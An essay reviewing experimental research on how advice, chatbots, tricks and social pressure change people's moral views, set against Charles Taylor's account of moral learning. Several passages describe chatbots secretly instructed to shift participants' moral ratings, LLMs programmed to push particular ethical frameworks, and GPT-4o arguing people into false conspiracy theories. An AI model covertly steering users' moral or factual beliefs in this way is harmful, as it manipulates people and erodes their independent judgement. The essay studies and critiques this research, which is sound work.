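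Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found much larger effects with trolley problems in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They asked ChatGPT several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking about a dilemma. In Footbridge, 63 per cent of those who read an answer in favour of the sacrifice thought it right to push the man, compared with 25 per cent of those who read an answer against it. When the researchers attributed the same answers to an unnamed moral adviser, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent.

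Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80 per cent of participants said the advice had not influenced them. But when asked what they would have answered without it, they still tended to side with the advice they had read.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025; published in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl then tested whether the arguments mattered. They kept the sentence with ChatGPT's recommendation but deleted the arguments for it for some of their 1,269 participants. The table gives the percentage who thought it right to push the man.

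| Adviser and type of advice | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75 | 18 |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77 | 23 |

None of the differences between advice with and without an argument was statistically significant, and in three of the four comparisons the advice without an argument had a slightly larger effect. This is firmer evidence than the laptop result because the sample was larger and the advice had a much bigger effect, which arguments could have increased. It also covers advice in both directions. However, ChatGPT's arguments were only a few sentences long, and many participants may already have thought of the main point on each side.

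The figures probably overstate how easily people change their minds. Participants read the advice before giving any verdict, so they had no earlier answer to stick to. Participants in the second and third laptop experiments had already answered once, and they moved much less. People in the experiments by Stanley and colleagues also moved much less, and most kept their first choice after reading reasons against it.

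Krügel and colleagues also excluded anyone who later misremembered the adviser or the advice. This is reasonable, since people can't follow advice they haven't taken in. But people who rejected the advice might be more likely to misremember it as agreeing with them. Excluding them would then make the advice look more influential than it was.

Krügel and colleagues think that moral dilemmas are unpleasant and that any advice offers an easy way out. Ikeda's results give this some support. People with a stronger fear of making mistakes were more influenced by advice from both experts and ChatGPT, and their trust in AI did not explain this. Krügel and colleagues also suggest that people decide to follow the advice first and find it plausible afterwards. Among those who followed it, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than people who thought the same words came from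 a moral adviser (4.3 against 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, when it included an argument). The researchers think the ChatGPT group could not appeal to the chatbot's moral authority, so they told themselves that the advice was convincing. They may instead have expected little of a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised.

Participants found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were no more likely to follow it, so their opinions of the advice were a poor guide to its influence. Similarly, people rate GPT-4o's moral reasoning highly, but this does not show that the reasoning is what persuades them.

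Someone who accepts a moral view after hearing it from an adviser may not have judged the reasons for it to be better. Among people who read advice from ChatGPT about Footbridge that gave no reasons, 77 per cent approved of pushing the man if the advice favoured it and 23 per cent if the advice opposed it. Taken at face value, these figures mean that at least 54 per cent would have accepted whichever view they were given, with no reasons from ChatGPT to persuade them.

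## Does changing one's mind show that the new view is better?

Advisers can persuade people to take either side of the same moral dilemma, but people might soon drop a view they adopted only on advice. Three sets of experiments give reason to doubt that someone has learned something even when she can defend her new view and still holds it weeks later. In each set, researchers shifted people's views in opposite directions.

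### Defending the opposite view

In the trick-questionnaire experiment by Hall and colleagues, 160 passers-by in a park rated twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Participants then turned back to the first page to explain three of their answers. As they turned the pages, a slip of paper came off and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two statements underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

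Participants detected 47 per cent of the reversals, including those they mentioned only when questioned afterwards. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and their unanimous ratings showed that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Not all of these participants had been indifferent, since the reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the scale. They missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original answers were at the ends of the scale.

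Some participants may have noticed more than they admitted. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues secretly switched photographs and faces that people had chosen, and found that people often noticed but kept quiet. Participants' pupils widened at the wrong picture even when they reported nothing. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), conducted in Argentina, found that people were less confident about altered answers, including those they had not corrected. So a person who defends a reversed answer may retain some trace of the original opinion, or may simply be too polite to point out the error.

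Politeness is a less likely explanation when the change lasts. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used a tablet to reverse some of 140 people's answers about Swedish politics, then asked about the same issues on paper a week later. Of the reversed answers that people had accepted, 41 per cent were still on the new side, while 12 per cent of the unaltered answers had switched sides.

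That comparison exaggerates the effect, because people mostly accepted reversals of answers they were unsure about and might have changed anyway. A fairer comparison also includes the reversals that people corrected. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, after a week, people had moved to the new side on about 26 per cent of all the reversed answers, still twice the rate for unaltered answers.

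The immediate change was larger when people had to explain the answers they had accepted. Nobody had given them an argument, so they had apparently persuaded themselves. Because the tablet always moved an answer to the opposite side, some supporters of a policy became opponents and vice versa.

### Chatbots that push in opposite directions

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested persuasion on 53 young people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each of four scenes, they discussed it for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. It brought up points such as the pressure the wrongdoer was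 under to lower a rating, and foreseeable harm or the alternatives the wrongdoer had neglected to raise one. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

The table gives the average ratings of the people who returned two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
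| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The sample was small, and the evidence that the chatbot can make people stricter comes from only 26 people, because only they had rated any of the scenes they discussed below 5. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time, may also explain some of the change. Someone who gives the manager an 8 in a moment of irritation will probably give a lower rating later, with or without a chatbot. Since the first rating determined which way the chatbot argued, this alone would move ratings in the chatbot's direction.

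Teng and colleagues say they excluded this explanation. They looked separately at high and low ratings of scenes that people had not discussed and found no reliable change over the five minutes, which supports the immediate effect. To check the lasting effect, they compared only the ratings just after the chat with those two weeks later, and the high ratings of undiscussed scenes also fell in that time. Some of the apparent lasting leniency may therefore be ordinary drift. To rule this out, they needed to compare the whole change in ratings of discussed scenes, from first to last, with the change in similar ratings of undiscussed scenes over the same period.

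The chatbot also always argued towards the middle of the scale. A conversation with no agenda might have moved people the same way, by reminding harsh judges of excuses and lenient judges of harms. Both kinds of judge may even have improved. If the manager's favouritism deserves a 6, someone who moves from 8 to 7 and someone who moves from 3 to 4 are both getting closer to the right rating. To cast doubt on the idea that people are learning, opposite movements would have to take similar people from the same starting view to conflicting ones.

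In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide a better test because they assigned people to chatbots at random. One chatbot argued from moral rules and duties (deontology) and the other from consequences (utilitarianism). In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with their chatbot and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

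In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does a lot of good. In the other ten, a similar act does less good, so both kinds of ethics reject it. Researchers can use the two sets to calculate separate scores for concern with outcomes and concern with rules:

outcome score = (share of harms rejected when they do little good) − (share rejected when they do much good)

rule score = (share rejected when they do much good) ÷ (1 − outcome score)

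For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten harms that do little good and five of the ten that do much good has an outcome score of 0.4 and a rule score of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. The published scores are standardised, so 0 is roughly the average.

Among people who talked to the rule-based chatbot, the average rule score rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and was still 0.37 two weeks later. Among people who talked to the outcome-based chatbot, the average outcome score rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and was still 0.44 two weeks later. Roughly three quarters of each change remained. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

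In a second study, 274 Americans either talked to one of the chatbots or judged the dilemmas alone. Each chatbot again raised the score it was meant to raise. Participants then gave their views on 11 policies that they imagined their local government was considering, including compulsory vaccination, the death penalty and a ban on most private gun ownership. According to the analysis, the rule-based chatbot, by raising people's rule scores, reduced their agreement with 10 of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The outcome-based chatbot had no reliable effect of this kind.

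The researchers estimate each of these indirect effects by multiplying the chatbot's effect on the rule score by the strength of the link between rule scores and opinions of the policy. People with high rule scores may dislike compulsory vaccination for some other reason, so the link does not prove that raising the score changes the opinion. The pattern is also odd if people had gained an insight into moral rules, because the estimated effect was less support for abortion rights as well as for torturing terrorists. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people became more wary of actively supporting something that might be wrong, and so preferred to leave the law alone.

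### Why acceptance and persistence are not enough

People can accept a worse moral view and keep it. If judging these dilemmas by rules is better, the people who moved towards judging by outcomes took up a worse view and mostly kept it for two weeks. If judging by outcomes is better, the same is true of the people who moved towards rules.

Someone's acceptance of view B is evidence that B is better only if people accept better views more readily than worse ones. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

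P(accepts B, if B is better) ÷ P(accepts B, if B is worse)

If a person has a 60 per cent chance of accepting view B whether it is better or worse than their old view, their acceptance is no evidence that B is better. If the chance is 60 per cent when B is better and 20 per cent when it is worse, acceptance is three times as likely when B is better. An observer who had thought both possibilities equally likely should then think B three times as likely to be better as to be worse. The same reasoning applies when someone keeps a view for two weeks or defends it well.

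People can also move equally towards two views that are not equally good. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that argued either for or against it. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. A fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories as false, so moving towards belief was nearly always a mistake.

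Large changes in belief were also more common among people who heard the case against a theory, a difference the averages did not show. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16 per cent of them, but in only 7 per cent of those who heard the case for a theory.

### Taylor's account of moral learning

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1989) proposes judging the step from one view to another instead of judging each view separately. He thinks people despair of settling moral disputes because they look for "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show who is right. A deep dispute may have no such criteria. But following Alasdair MacIntyre, Taylor argues that we can sometimes convincingly explain the step from view A to view B as a gain in understanding, and can't explain the step from B to A as convincingly. He concludes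 that B is then better than A.

This is easiest to see in perception. A man walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant. He rubs his eyes, looks carefully, and still sees it. Although an elephant in a classroom is very unlikely, he trusts the second look more than the first because he knows that looking carefully corrects mistakes.

Taylor's moral example is Pete, who screams at his parents, is arrogant with his younger siblings and always feels cheated. He realises he has been assuming, without ever putting it into words, that his family owes him more because he is the eldest. He would never have agreed to that principle if someone had stated it, and he drops it once he sees that he has been relying on it. He could go back only by relying on it again without noticing, so his change of mind was a gain.

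Taylor describes two other ways a step from A to B can be a gain. B may make sense of difficulties that A's supporters kept running into. Followers of Aristotle struggled to say what keeps a cannonball moving after it leaves the cannon, and theories of inertia explained why this was the wrong question. B may also develop something that A's supporters already accepted but gave little weight. People who watched gruesome executions in the eighteenth century also thought pain was bad, but they believed that a terrible crime disturbed the order of the universe and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. Without that belief, they would have had much less reason to set aside their dislike of pain.

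In all these cases, the claim is only that B is better than A. A third view might be better than both.

In the laptop case, suppose Tom has thought only about the price until Anna reminds him that his uncle is counting on him. Tom realises that he has left out something important. Anna already knows about the extra $100, so to adopt Tom's old view she would have to forget the uncle, which would be a loss. But if Tom is behind on his rent and Anna hasn't considered that, moving away from her view might also correct an omission. They should then look for a view that accounts for both the uncle and the rent.

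Something similar may have happened in the first study by Lyu and colleagues. The outcome-based chatbot raised concern with outcomes but barely changed rule scores, and the rule-based chatbot barely changed outcome scores. Perhaps each chatbot drew people's attention to something they had neglected, and both groups gained. In the second study, however, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot had an average outcome score of −0.59, compared with 0.01 for people who judged alone. Their concern with rules seems to have grown partly at the expense of their concern with outcomes.

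A person can also wrongly think they have corrected an error. Pete accepted a description of his feelings that his parents and a social worker had given him. If a persuasive uncle had told him instead that eldest children deserve more, and that he felt guilty only because his parents had always made him give way, Pete might have found that just as illuminating.

### Offering both steps

One way to check is to argue equally well for moving from view A to view B and for moving from B to A, and see whether people accept one move far more readily than the other. Experimenters could recruit people who are undecided between A and B and randomly assign half of them to hear the case for A and then the case for B. The other half would hear the same cases in the opposite order. If people just follow whoever spoke last, most of the first group will end up with B and most of the second with A. If B corrects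 an error in A, most people in both groups should end up with B, because the first group will move to it and the second will keep it. Lyu and colleagues could have run a version of this experiment by having participants swap chatbots halfway through.

A simpler method is to argue against whatever people already think. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes a study in which a chatbot challenges people's first verdicts on trolley problems. But people who would push the man off the footbridge probably differ in other ways from people who would not. If one group switches more often, its members may just be less stubborn. Randomly assigning undecided people avoids this problem but leaves out anyone with a firm view.

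"Equally well argued" is hard to define. If B is better, there will probably be better arguments for it, and an experimenter who weakens them to make the contest fair will hide the difference the test is meant to find. It makes more sense to give both sides the same time, length, skill and duty to be accurate, and let each make its best case. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.0 points when arguing against them, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for them. Moral arguments can mislead without stating anything false, so a rule about accuracy may help less with them.

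People may also accept one change of view more readily than another for a bad reason. In the laptop experiments, selfish advice moved people further than altruistic advice did, but this hardly shows that selfishness is wiser, since an extra $100 is tempting. So experimenters should also ask people who change their minds what was wrong with their old view. The answer is more convincing if people who still hold the old view hear it and admit that they had overlooked the same thing.

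### More information, the best reply and later endorsement

Another test is to give people more information. Tom could ask his uncle why he wants the laptop and how he would feel about losing it. If Tom would give up his view if he learned these facts, he has a reason to distrust it now. However, this test mainly helps find mistakes about facts, and two well-informed people can still disagree about what matters.

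People should also hear the best reply to their new view. When a chatbot had argued participants into a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told them that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had been at the start. But people who had heard the case against a theory did not then face an equally determined reply, so we can't compare how well the two changes in belief would have held up. Learning about the deception may also have lowered belief more than the rebuttal did. In the two studies of moral chatbots, participants did not hear the opposing chatbot.

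Finally, researchers can ask people some weeks later, once they know how the change came about, whether they still endorse it. In the experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, participants did not know about the trick when they answered again after a week. Someone who drops a view on learning that it began with a trick probably had little other reason to hold it, while someone who keeps it may have found good reasons since. Pete would pass this test, since he knows how he came to change and still thinks his old behaviour was unjustified.

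The weakness of this test is that the person who has changed is also the judge, and converts usually approve of their conversion. Researchers would also have to ask people who had moved in the opposite direction. If both groups were equally happy with their change, their approval would not favour either view.

### Better by whose standards?

Some people think one moral view can be better than another only by some person's standards. They can still accept much of Taylor's account. If Tom cares about his uncle but had forgotten to consider him, his new view is better by his own standards. But they reject the further claim that it is better regardless of anyone's standards.

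Taylor sets out the reasoning behind this position. Modern science describes a universe without values, so it seems that values must be attitudes people project onto it. It is convenient when those attitudes coincide, but that does not make them right. On this view, if nearly everyone who heard both cases ended up with B, researchers would have learned only about human psychology, since creatures with different feelings might move to A just as reliably.

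Taylor replies that moral goals are not like ordinary wants. A man who stops wanting strawberry ice cream has no reason to act on his earlier wish, but we think something has gone wrong with a man who stops caring whether he is cruel. Taylor argues that people cannot make sense of their lives, or decide what to do, without judgements like the one about cruelty, and he sees no reason to give them up because of a picture of the universe taken from natural science. This is a good reason to keep making moral judgements, but it does not prove that they can be true independently of anyone's standards, because people might be unable to live without a mistaken idea.

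Another objection is that people with different standards will disagree about what counts as an omission. Taylor mentions Berber tribesmen who, on one account, think a family's honour depends so heavily on its women's chastity that a man may have a duty to kill a relative who has lost hers. A critic will say the tribesmen have overlooked the woman's worth as a human being, and they may answer that the critic has overlooked honour. Each side can then describe a change to its own view as a gain.

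In response, Taylor suggests that people in every culture seem to have some sense that human beings are especially important. He thinks that once they can imagine respecting everyone equally, it will seem right to them unless they see a stronger reason against it. Opponents of votes for women, for example, had to argue that equality would be fine if women were as capable as men, but that they were not, and experience could disprove that claim. Taylor concedes, however, that arguments alone may not get people to see their own society as one among many, that people may lose something valuable when they do, and that some disputes may have no rational solution.

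If most Americans in an experiment accepted B and refused to go back to A, researchers would have to repeat it with people who start from very different moral assumptions before concluding that B is better. If those people preferred A just as firmly, Taylor could say that one of the groups had not yet seen what it was missing, but we could not tell from the experiment which group that was.

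## What makes people open or closed to another moral view?

Whether people accept another moral view depends partly on things that have little to do with its merits. They may hold their own view too firmly to consider an alternative, or dislike what the alternative would require of them. How someone presents the view to them also matters, as does how many people around them share it.

### Moral conviction

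Two people can oppose the death penalty equally strongly, one because it is expensive and the other because she thinks killing is wrong. Psychologists would say that only the second has a moral conviction. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies that measure moral conviction by asking people how closely their feelings about an issue reflect their core moral beliefs, which lets people decide for themselves which issues are moral.

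People are less willing to accept an authority's decision when it goes against a strong moral conviction. In 2006, the US Supreme Court upheld states' power to legalise physician-assisted suicide. Whether people accepted the ruling depended more on the strength of their moral convictions about assisted suicide than on how legitimate they had previously thought the Court was. In an experiment, people read about a legal decision and then filled in a questionnaire with a pen they were supposed to return. They were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had gone against their moral convictions than if it had agreed with them.

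Someone can reject a ruling and still be willing to reconsider her moral view. When she hears about the Court's decision, she learns what the law is, not whether assisted suicide is right, so she has little reason to change her mind. Moral conviction can also help people resist bad instructions. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, volunteers received orders to give another person real, mildly painful shocks. The more immoral they thought this was, the more often they disobeyed.

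Skitka and colleagues also say that moral convictions "inoculate" people against majority opinion, which is too strong, judging by an experiment they cite. In *Opposing torture*, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) studied 163 psychology students who had said they opposed torturing suspected terrorists. Each student joined what seemed to be an online group of five, but the experimenters had invented the other four members, who gave their opinions first. For some students, all four supported torture, while for others, one slightly opposed it.

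Before the session, the students' average answer about torture was −2.28 on a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support). In front of the group it was −0.20, and 80 per cent of the students expressed less opposition than before. The researchers had selected people who opposed torture and had no comparison group that answered without facing a majority, so some of this change may be ordinary drift in people's answers, but probably not most of it.

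Students with stronger moral convictions moved less, even after the researchers accounted for how certain they were and how important the issue was to them. But moral conviction explained only another 2 per cent of the variation in students' answers. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a student with the strongest possible moral conviction, but otherwise average, would still have moved about 1.7 points towards supporting torture, compared with 2.1 for the average student. Having one ally who slightly opposed torture made more difference, reducing the movement by about 0.9 points.

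### Treating a moral view as a fact

People may resist changing their moral convictions partly because they regard them as facts. Skitka and colleagues report that, across 21 issues, the strength of people's moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with how objectively true they thought their position was.

*The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs* (Goodwin and Darley, 2009) reviews the pair's own experiments on people who treat moral claims as having correct answers. They asked participants whether a moral claim could have a correct answer, and told them that someone else disagreed with them about it. One claim, quoted in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, was that it is bad to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday. Participants who said the other person was surely mistaken counted as more objectivist than those who said perhaps neither person was mistaken.

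Goodwin and Darley found that objectivists, who believe that moral disputes have factual answers, were less open to opponents than other people were. They were less comfortable with the idea of sharing a room with someone who disagreed with them, more likely to say that this person was not moral, and less likely to think that they could ever give up their own belief. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for how strongly people agreed with each claim. Some philosophers have thought that objectivists should be more willing to listen, because an opponent may have noticed a fact they missed, whereas people who see a moral dispute as a clash of tastes have less reason to listen.

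Objectivists may be less open because they think of fewer reasons why someone might disagree. Asked to explain a disagreement about robbery, one wrote that the other person "obviously has no values", while a less objectivist participant suggested that the other person might be a hedonist. Goodwin and Darley also gave people a puzzle about a stack of five blocks, in which the second from the top is green and the fourth is not. They asked whether a green block is definitely directly on top of one that isn't green. The answer is yes, though many people think they can't tell. If the third block is green, it sits on the fourth, and if it isn't, the second sits on it. People who solved the puzzle, which requires considering both possibilities, tended to treat moral claims as less objective (a correlation of 0.36).

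All of this evidence is correlational, and the question about who is mistaken partly measures confidence. A person can believe that a moral question has a correct answer and still doubt that she has found it. Goodwin and Darley let such people answer "It could be that you are mistaken", but someone who chooses that answer is very different from someone who says the other person is surely wrong.

People may also have social reasons for calling a moral claim objective or relative. In *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025), participants saw relativists, who think moral claims are true only relative to some standard, as more tolerant than objectivists but less serious about morality. So someone who wants to seem tolerant might call a claim relative. However, telling participants that they would be evaluated by someone who agreed or disagreed with them had no detectable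 effect on how objectivist their answers were.

They also doubt that relativism makes people more willing to learn from opponents, since a relativist may think there is no objective truth to learn. Being open to another moral view involves thinking that it could be better than your own. Tom could say that he might one day give up his view about the laptop, just as he might stop liking olives, without thinking that Anna's view could be better than his. To think that, he needs some standard by which he could be wrong, even if it is only his own. People who believe there is a correct answer and doubt that they have it are probably best placed to learn from someone else.

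### Thinking oneself more moral than most

People may also dismiss other moral views because they think they are more moral than the people who hold those views. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (Tappin and McKay, 2016), 270 people rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so). Ten of the traits were about morality, such as "honest" and "deceptive".

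Some of the difference between these ratings could be reasonable. People know more about themselves than about strangers, so an honest person might cautiously rate the average person nearer the middle of the scale. To allow for this, Tappin and McKay measured how closely each participant's self-ratings matched the average self-ratings of the whole group. The closer the match, the more accurately the participant could judge others by their own traits, and the less reason they had to rate others differently.

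In the published averages, people rated themselves 5.9 on the good moral traits and 1.9 on the bad ones, a gap of 3.9 points before rounding. They rated the average person 4.4 and 3.4, a gap of 1.0. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that people's limited knowledge of others would justify a gap of only about 1.2 points in their self-ratings. Tappin and McKay conclude that nearly everyone irrationally inflated their moral qualities, and did so more than they inflated their competence or sociability.

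The study didn't test whether feeling morally superior makes people reject other moral views. A woman who thinks she is unusually honest may still take advice from a friend she considers wise. But if she thinks most people are less moral than she is, she has an easy explanation for why they disagree with her. According to *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, people may also disparage others' morals when a comparison threatens their sense of superiority.

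### What accepting the view would cost

Giving up a moral conviction can feel like giving up part of oneself. Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, asked people in the United States and India whether their positions on various issues expressed who they were as individuals or as members of a group. In all three studies, people who said a position expressed their individual identity tended to hold it with more moral conviction. Whether it expressed their group identity did not independently predict moral conviction.

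Accepting another view may also mean admitting to having done wrong. *Do-Gooder Derogation* (Minson and Monin, 2011) describes an earlier experiment in which participants saw a line-up of burglary suspects where the obvious culprit was the only African American. Observers preferred a person who had refused to choose a suspect and called the task offensive to one who had accused the Black suspect. But participants who had already accused him disliked the person who refused. They took the refusal as an implied criticism.

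Minson and Monin looked for the same reaction in meat eaters. They asked 47 students who ate meat for three words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47 per cent gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The students also rated people's morality from −3 to 3. They gave vegetarians 0.53 and other people 0.21, a gap of 0.32, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89. Students who expected a larger gap tended to give more negative words (a correlation of −0.52). The students rated themselves 1.60, so they could concede that vegetarians were slightly more moral than most meat eaters and still place themselves above both groups.

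People who already dislike vegetarians may expect the worst of them, so the correlation does not show that expecting criticism causes dislike. In a second study, 255 meat eaters rated vegetarians either before or after answering questions about how vegetarians would judge them. Those who answered the questions first rated vegetarians about a third of a standard deviation lower, which is good evidence of a small causal effect.

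These reactions should make people most resistant to views more demanding than their own. Anna's view implies that Tom is about to wrong his uncle, and perhaps that he has wronged others in the same way before. If Tom's view is right, Anna has only been stricter with herself than she needed to be. So Tom has a motive for rejecting Anna's view that she doesn't have for rejecting his, whichever view is better. Accepting her view would also cost him $100.

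The resistance should be weaker when the demand falls on somebody else. In the Hong Kong experiment with chatbots, people moved further towards stricter verdicts than towards more lenient ones, but they were judging strangers, so a stricter verdict required no sacrifice from them. In the laptop experiments, where people imagined giving up the money themselves, the selfish advice had the larger effect. The studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

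People can also dislike the messenger and still accept the message. In Minson and Monin's second study, students who thought about being judged before rating vegetarians supported eating meat slightly less than the others did (4.92 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had not predicted this difference, and it was not statistically reliable by the usual standard. They suggest that students who had already criticised vegetarians felt less need to defend eating meat. If so, people who complain about a do-gooder may be starting to agree with her, but showing this would take a larger study.

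People sometimes expect harsher criticism than they get. In a follow-up survey, meat eaters expected vegetarians to rate meat eaters' morality at −1.14, but vegetarians rated it at −0.33. *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* (Judge, Fernando and Tan, 2019) found that people expected more reproach from a vegan who appealed to moral duty than from one who appealed to consequences, and liked the first vegan less. Someone who wants others to consider a demanding view may therefore do better to explain what good it would do than to tell them they are obliged to follow it.

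### Personal stories and facts

Many people think they would respect a moral opponent who had good evidence. In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) asked 251 people what would make them respect an opposing moral opinion. About 56 per cent mentioned facts and 21 per cent personal experience.

In practice, people respected opponents more for citing personal experience than for citing facts. In one experiment, 177 people read about opponents who based their views on tax, coal or guns either on facts or on something that had happened to them, such as losing a job because of new coal regulations. They respected those who cited experience more, by 0.38 standard deviations. In another experiment, 425 people read opinion articles from the New York Times, and the difference was 0.54. There were only four articles, so differences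 in writing style could explain part of it.

Kubin and colleagues also sent a research assistant to talk about guns with 153 people in public places in North Carolina. The assistant always took the opposite side, supporting it with either facts or personal experiences. People treated the assistant as more rational, and with more respect, when they heard personal experiences rather than facts. In 137 interviews on CNN and Fox News, hosts treated guests who relied on experience as only slightly more rational, and did not show them reliably more respect.

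The most effective stories were about harm and relevant to the issue. A person who had used a gun to protect his family earned more respect for his views on guns than one who had taken a firearm safety course. A story about an unrelated bankruptcy worked no better than facts. Kubin and colleagues think stories work because people doubt an opponent's facts more than his experiences. An opponent who offered facts still earned more respect than one who gave no reason.

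The researchers' pooled estimate of the effect on respect, 1.86 standard deviations, looks far too large, because no individual result in the article comes close to it. More importantly, they chose not to study whether stories change people's views. Tom might respect Anna more after hearing how badly a broken promise once hurt her, and still sell the laptop online. Respecting someone's story is also little help in judging which view is better, since both sides of a dispute usually have stories. One person supports gun control because a stray bullet hit his daughter, and another opposes it because he once needed a gun to defend his family.

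### Conversations that change views

Stories can change people's views when they are part of a longer conversation. In deep canvassing, a canvasser at the door asks people about their experiences, listens without judging them and shares a story in return. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this in Miami in 2015 with roughly ten-minute conversations about transgender people. Voters who had these conversations were less prejudiced than voters who had talked about recycling, and the difference lasted at least three months.

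In a later experiment on attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants, Kalla and Broockman compared conversations that contained only arguments with otherwise identical ones in which people also exchanged stories. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Conversations with stories made people's attitudes less hostile for at least four months, but only by about 0.08 standard deviations. That is roughly equivalent to three people in 100 changing sides on a question that divides people evenly.

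This is better evidence of a change in moral views than the experiments on respect, because the researchers measured attitudes to the issue and not just to the person talking about it. It also fits the findings about reproach, since people have less to defend themselves against when a canvasser listens without judging. But the researchers didn't ask voters whether they thought their new view was better than the old one or only felt more sympathy for the people concerned.

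Another technique is moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to values the listener already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued for same-sex marriage to conservatives by saying that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans, and for military spending to liberals by saying that the military helps poor people escape disadvantage. These arguments won more support than ones based on values more typical of the other side.

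Moral reframing can change a person's verdict without changing the value behind it. Anna could persuade Tom to keep his promise by pointing out that his uncle often buys second-hand electronics and will pay well for them in future. Tom would then sell the laptop to his uncle, but he would still be deciding by price and have no reason to think Anna's value was wiser than his. Reframing is therefore useful for building a coalition, but it is a poor test of whether people can recognise a better value.

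### Going along with other people

The students who softened their opposition to torture answered again after they thought they had disconnected from the group. Their private answers averaged −0.23, almost the same as their public average of −0.20. Aramovich and colleagues conclude that the group had changed what the students thought, not just what they were willing to say.

That may be right, but the students gave their private answer only moments after the public one, and they still expected to meet the group for a discussion. Some may have repeated their answer to be consistent, or to avoid going into the discussion with an opinion they had just denied. The group members also didn't give reasons for their opinions, whereas people in a structured discussion would, so the students learned only that others disagreed with them.

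People seem to conform more when they are unsure what is right. *Truth, control, and value motivations* describes an experiment in which people judged behaviour after hearing the view of a unanimous majority. They were more likely to follow the majority on ambiguous cases, such as telling a friend that she doesn't look fat in her jeans when she does, than on clear ones, such as murder. This is fairly sensible, because other people's opinions are more useful when one's own evidence is weak. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* concludes from early findings that people conform less when important values are at stake, although it cites experiments in which people followed a majority on moral dilemmas.

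It is less clear how long moral conformity lasts. In the best-known test of duration, which was about beauty, Huang, Kendrick and Yu found in 2014 that people who had learned how others rated a face shifted their own ratings towards the group's, but for no more than three days. People may hold on to a moral opinion for longer, especially if they have defended it in public, or drop it sooner once they are back among friends who disagree with the group. To find out, researchers would have to question the students privately some weeks later, along with a comparison group that had never met the majority.

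Majority agreement may also make people less open to anyone who later disagrees. Goodwin and Darley's *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective...* (2012) reports later experiments in which people regarded a moral belief as more objective when they thought many others shared it. So someone who adopts a view because everyone around her holds it may come to see it as a fact.

Yet people often know that many others disagree with them and keep their beliefs anyway. Kerem Oktar, who led the Princeton study of philosophy students, and Tania Lombrozo asked people to reflect on disagreement in society about controversial issues. The large majority did not question their own views. This need not be stubbornness, because disagreement is a reason to doubt a belief only if the people who disagree are reasonably well placed to judge and the question has a right answer. A person who thinks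 that her opponents are misinformed, or that the question is a matter of taste, can consistently keep her belief.

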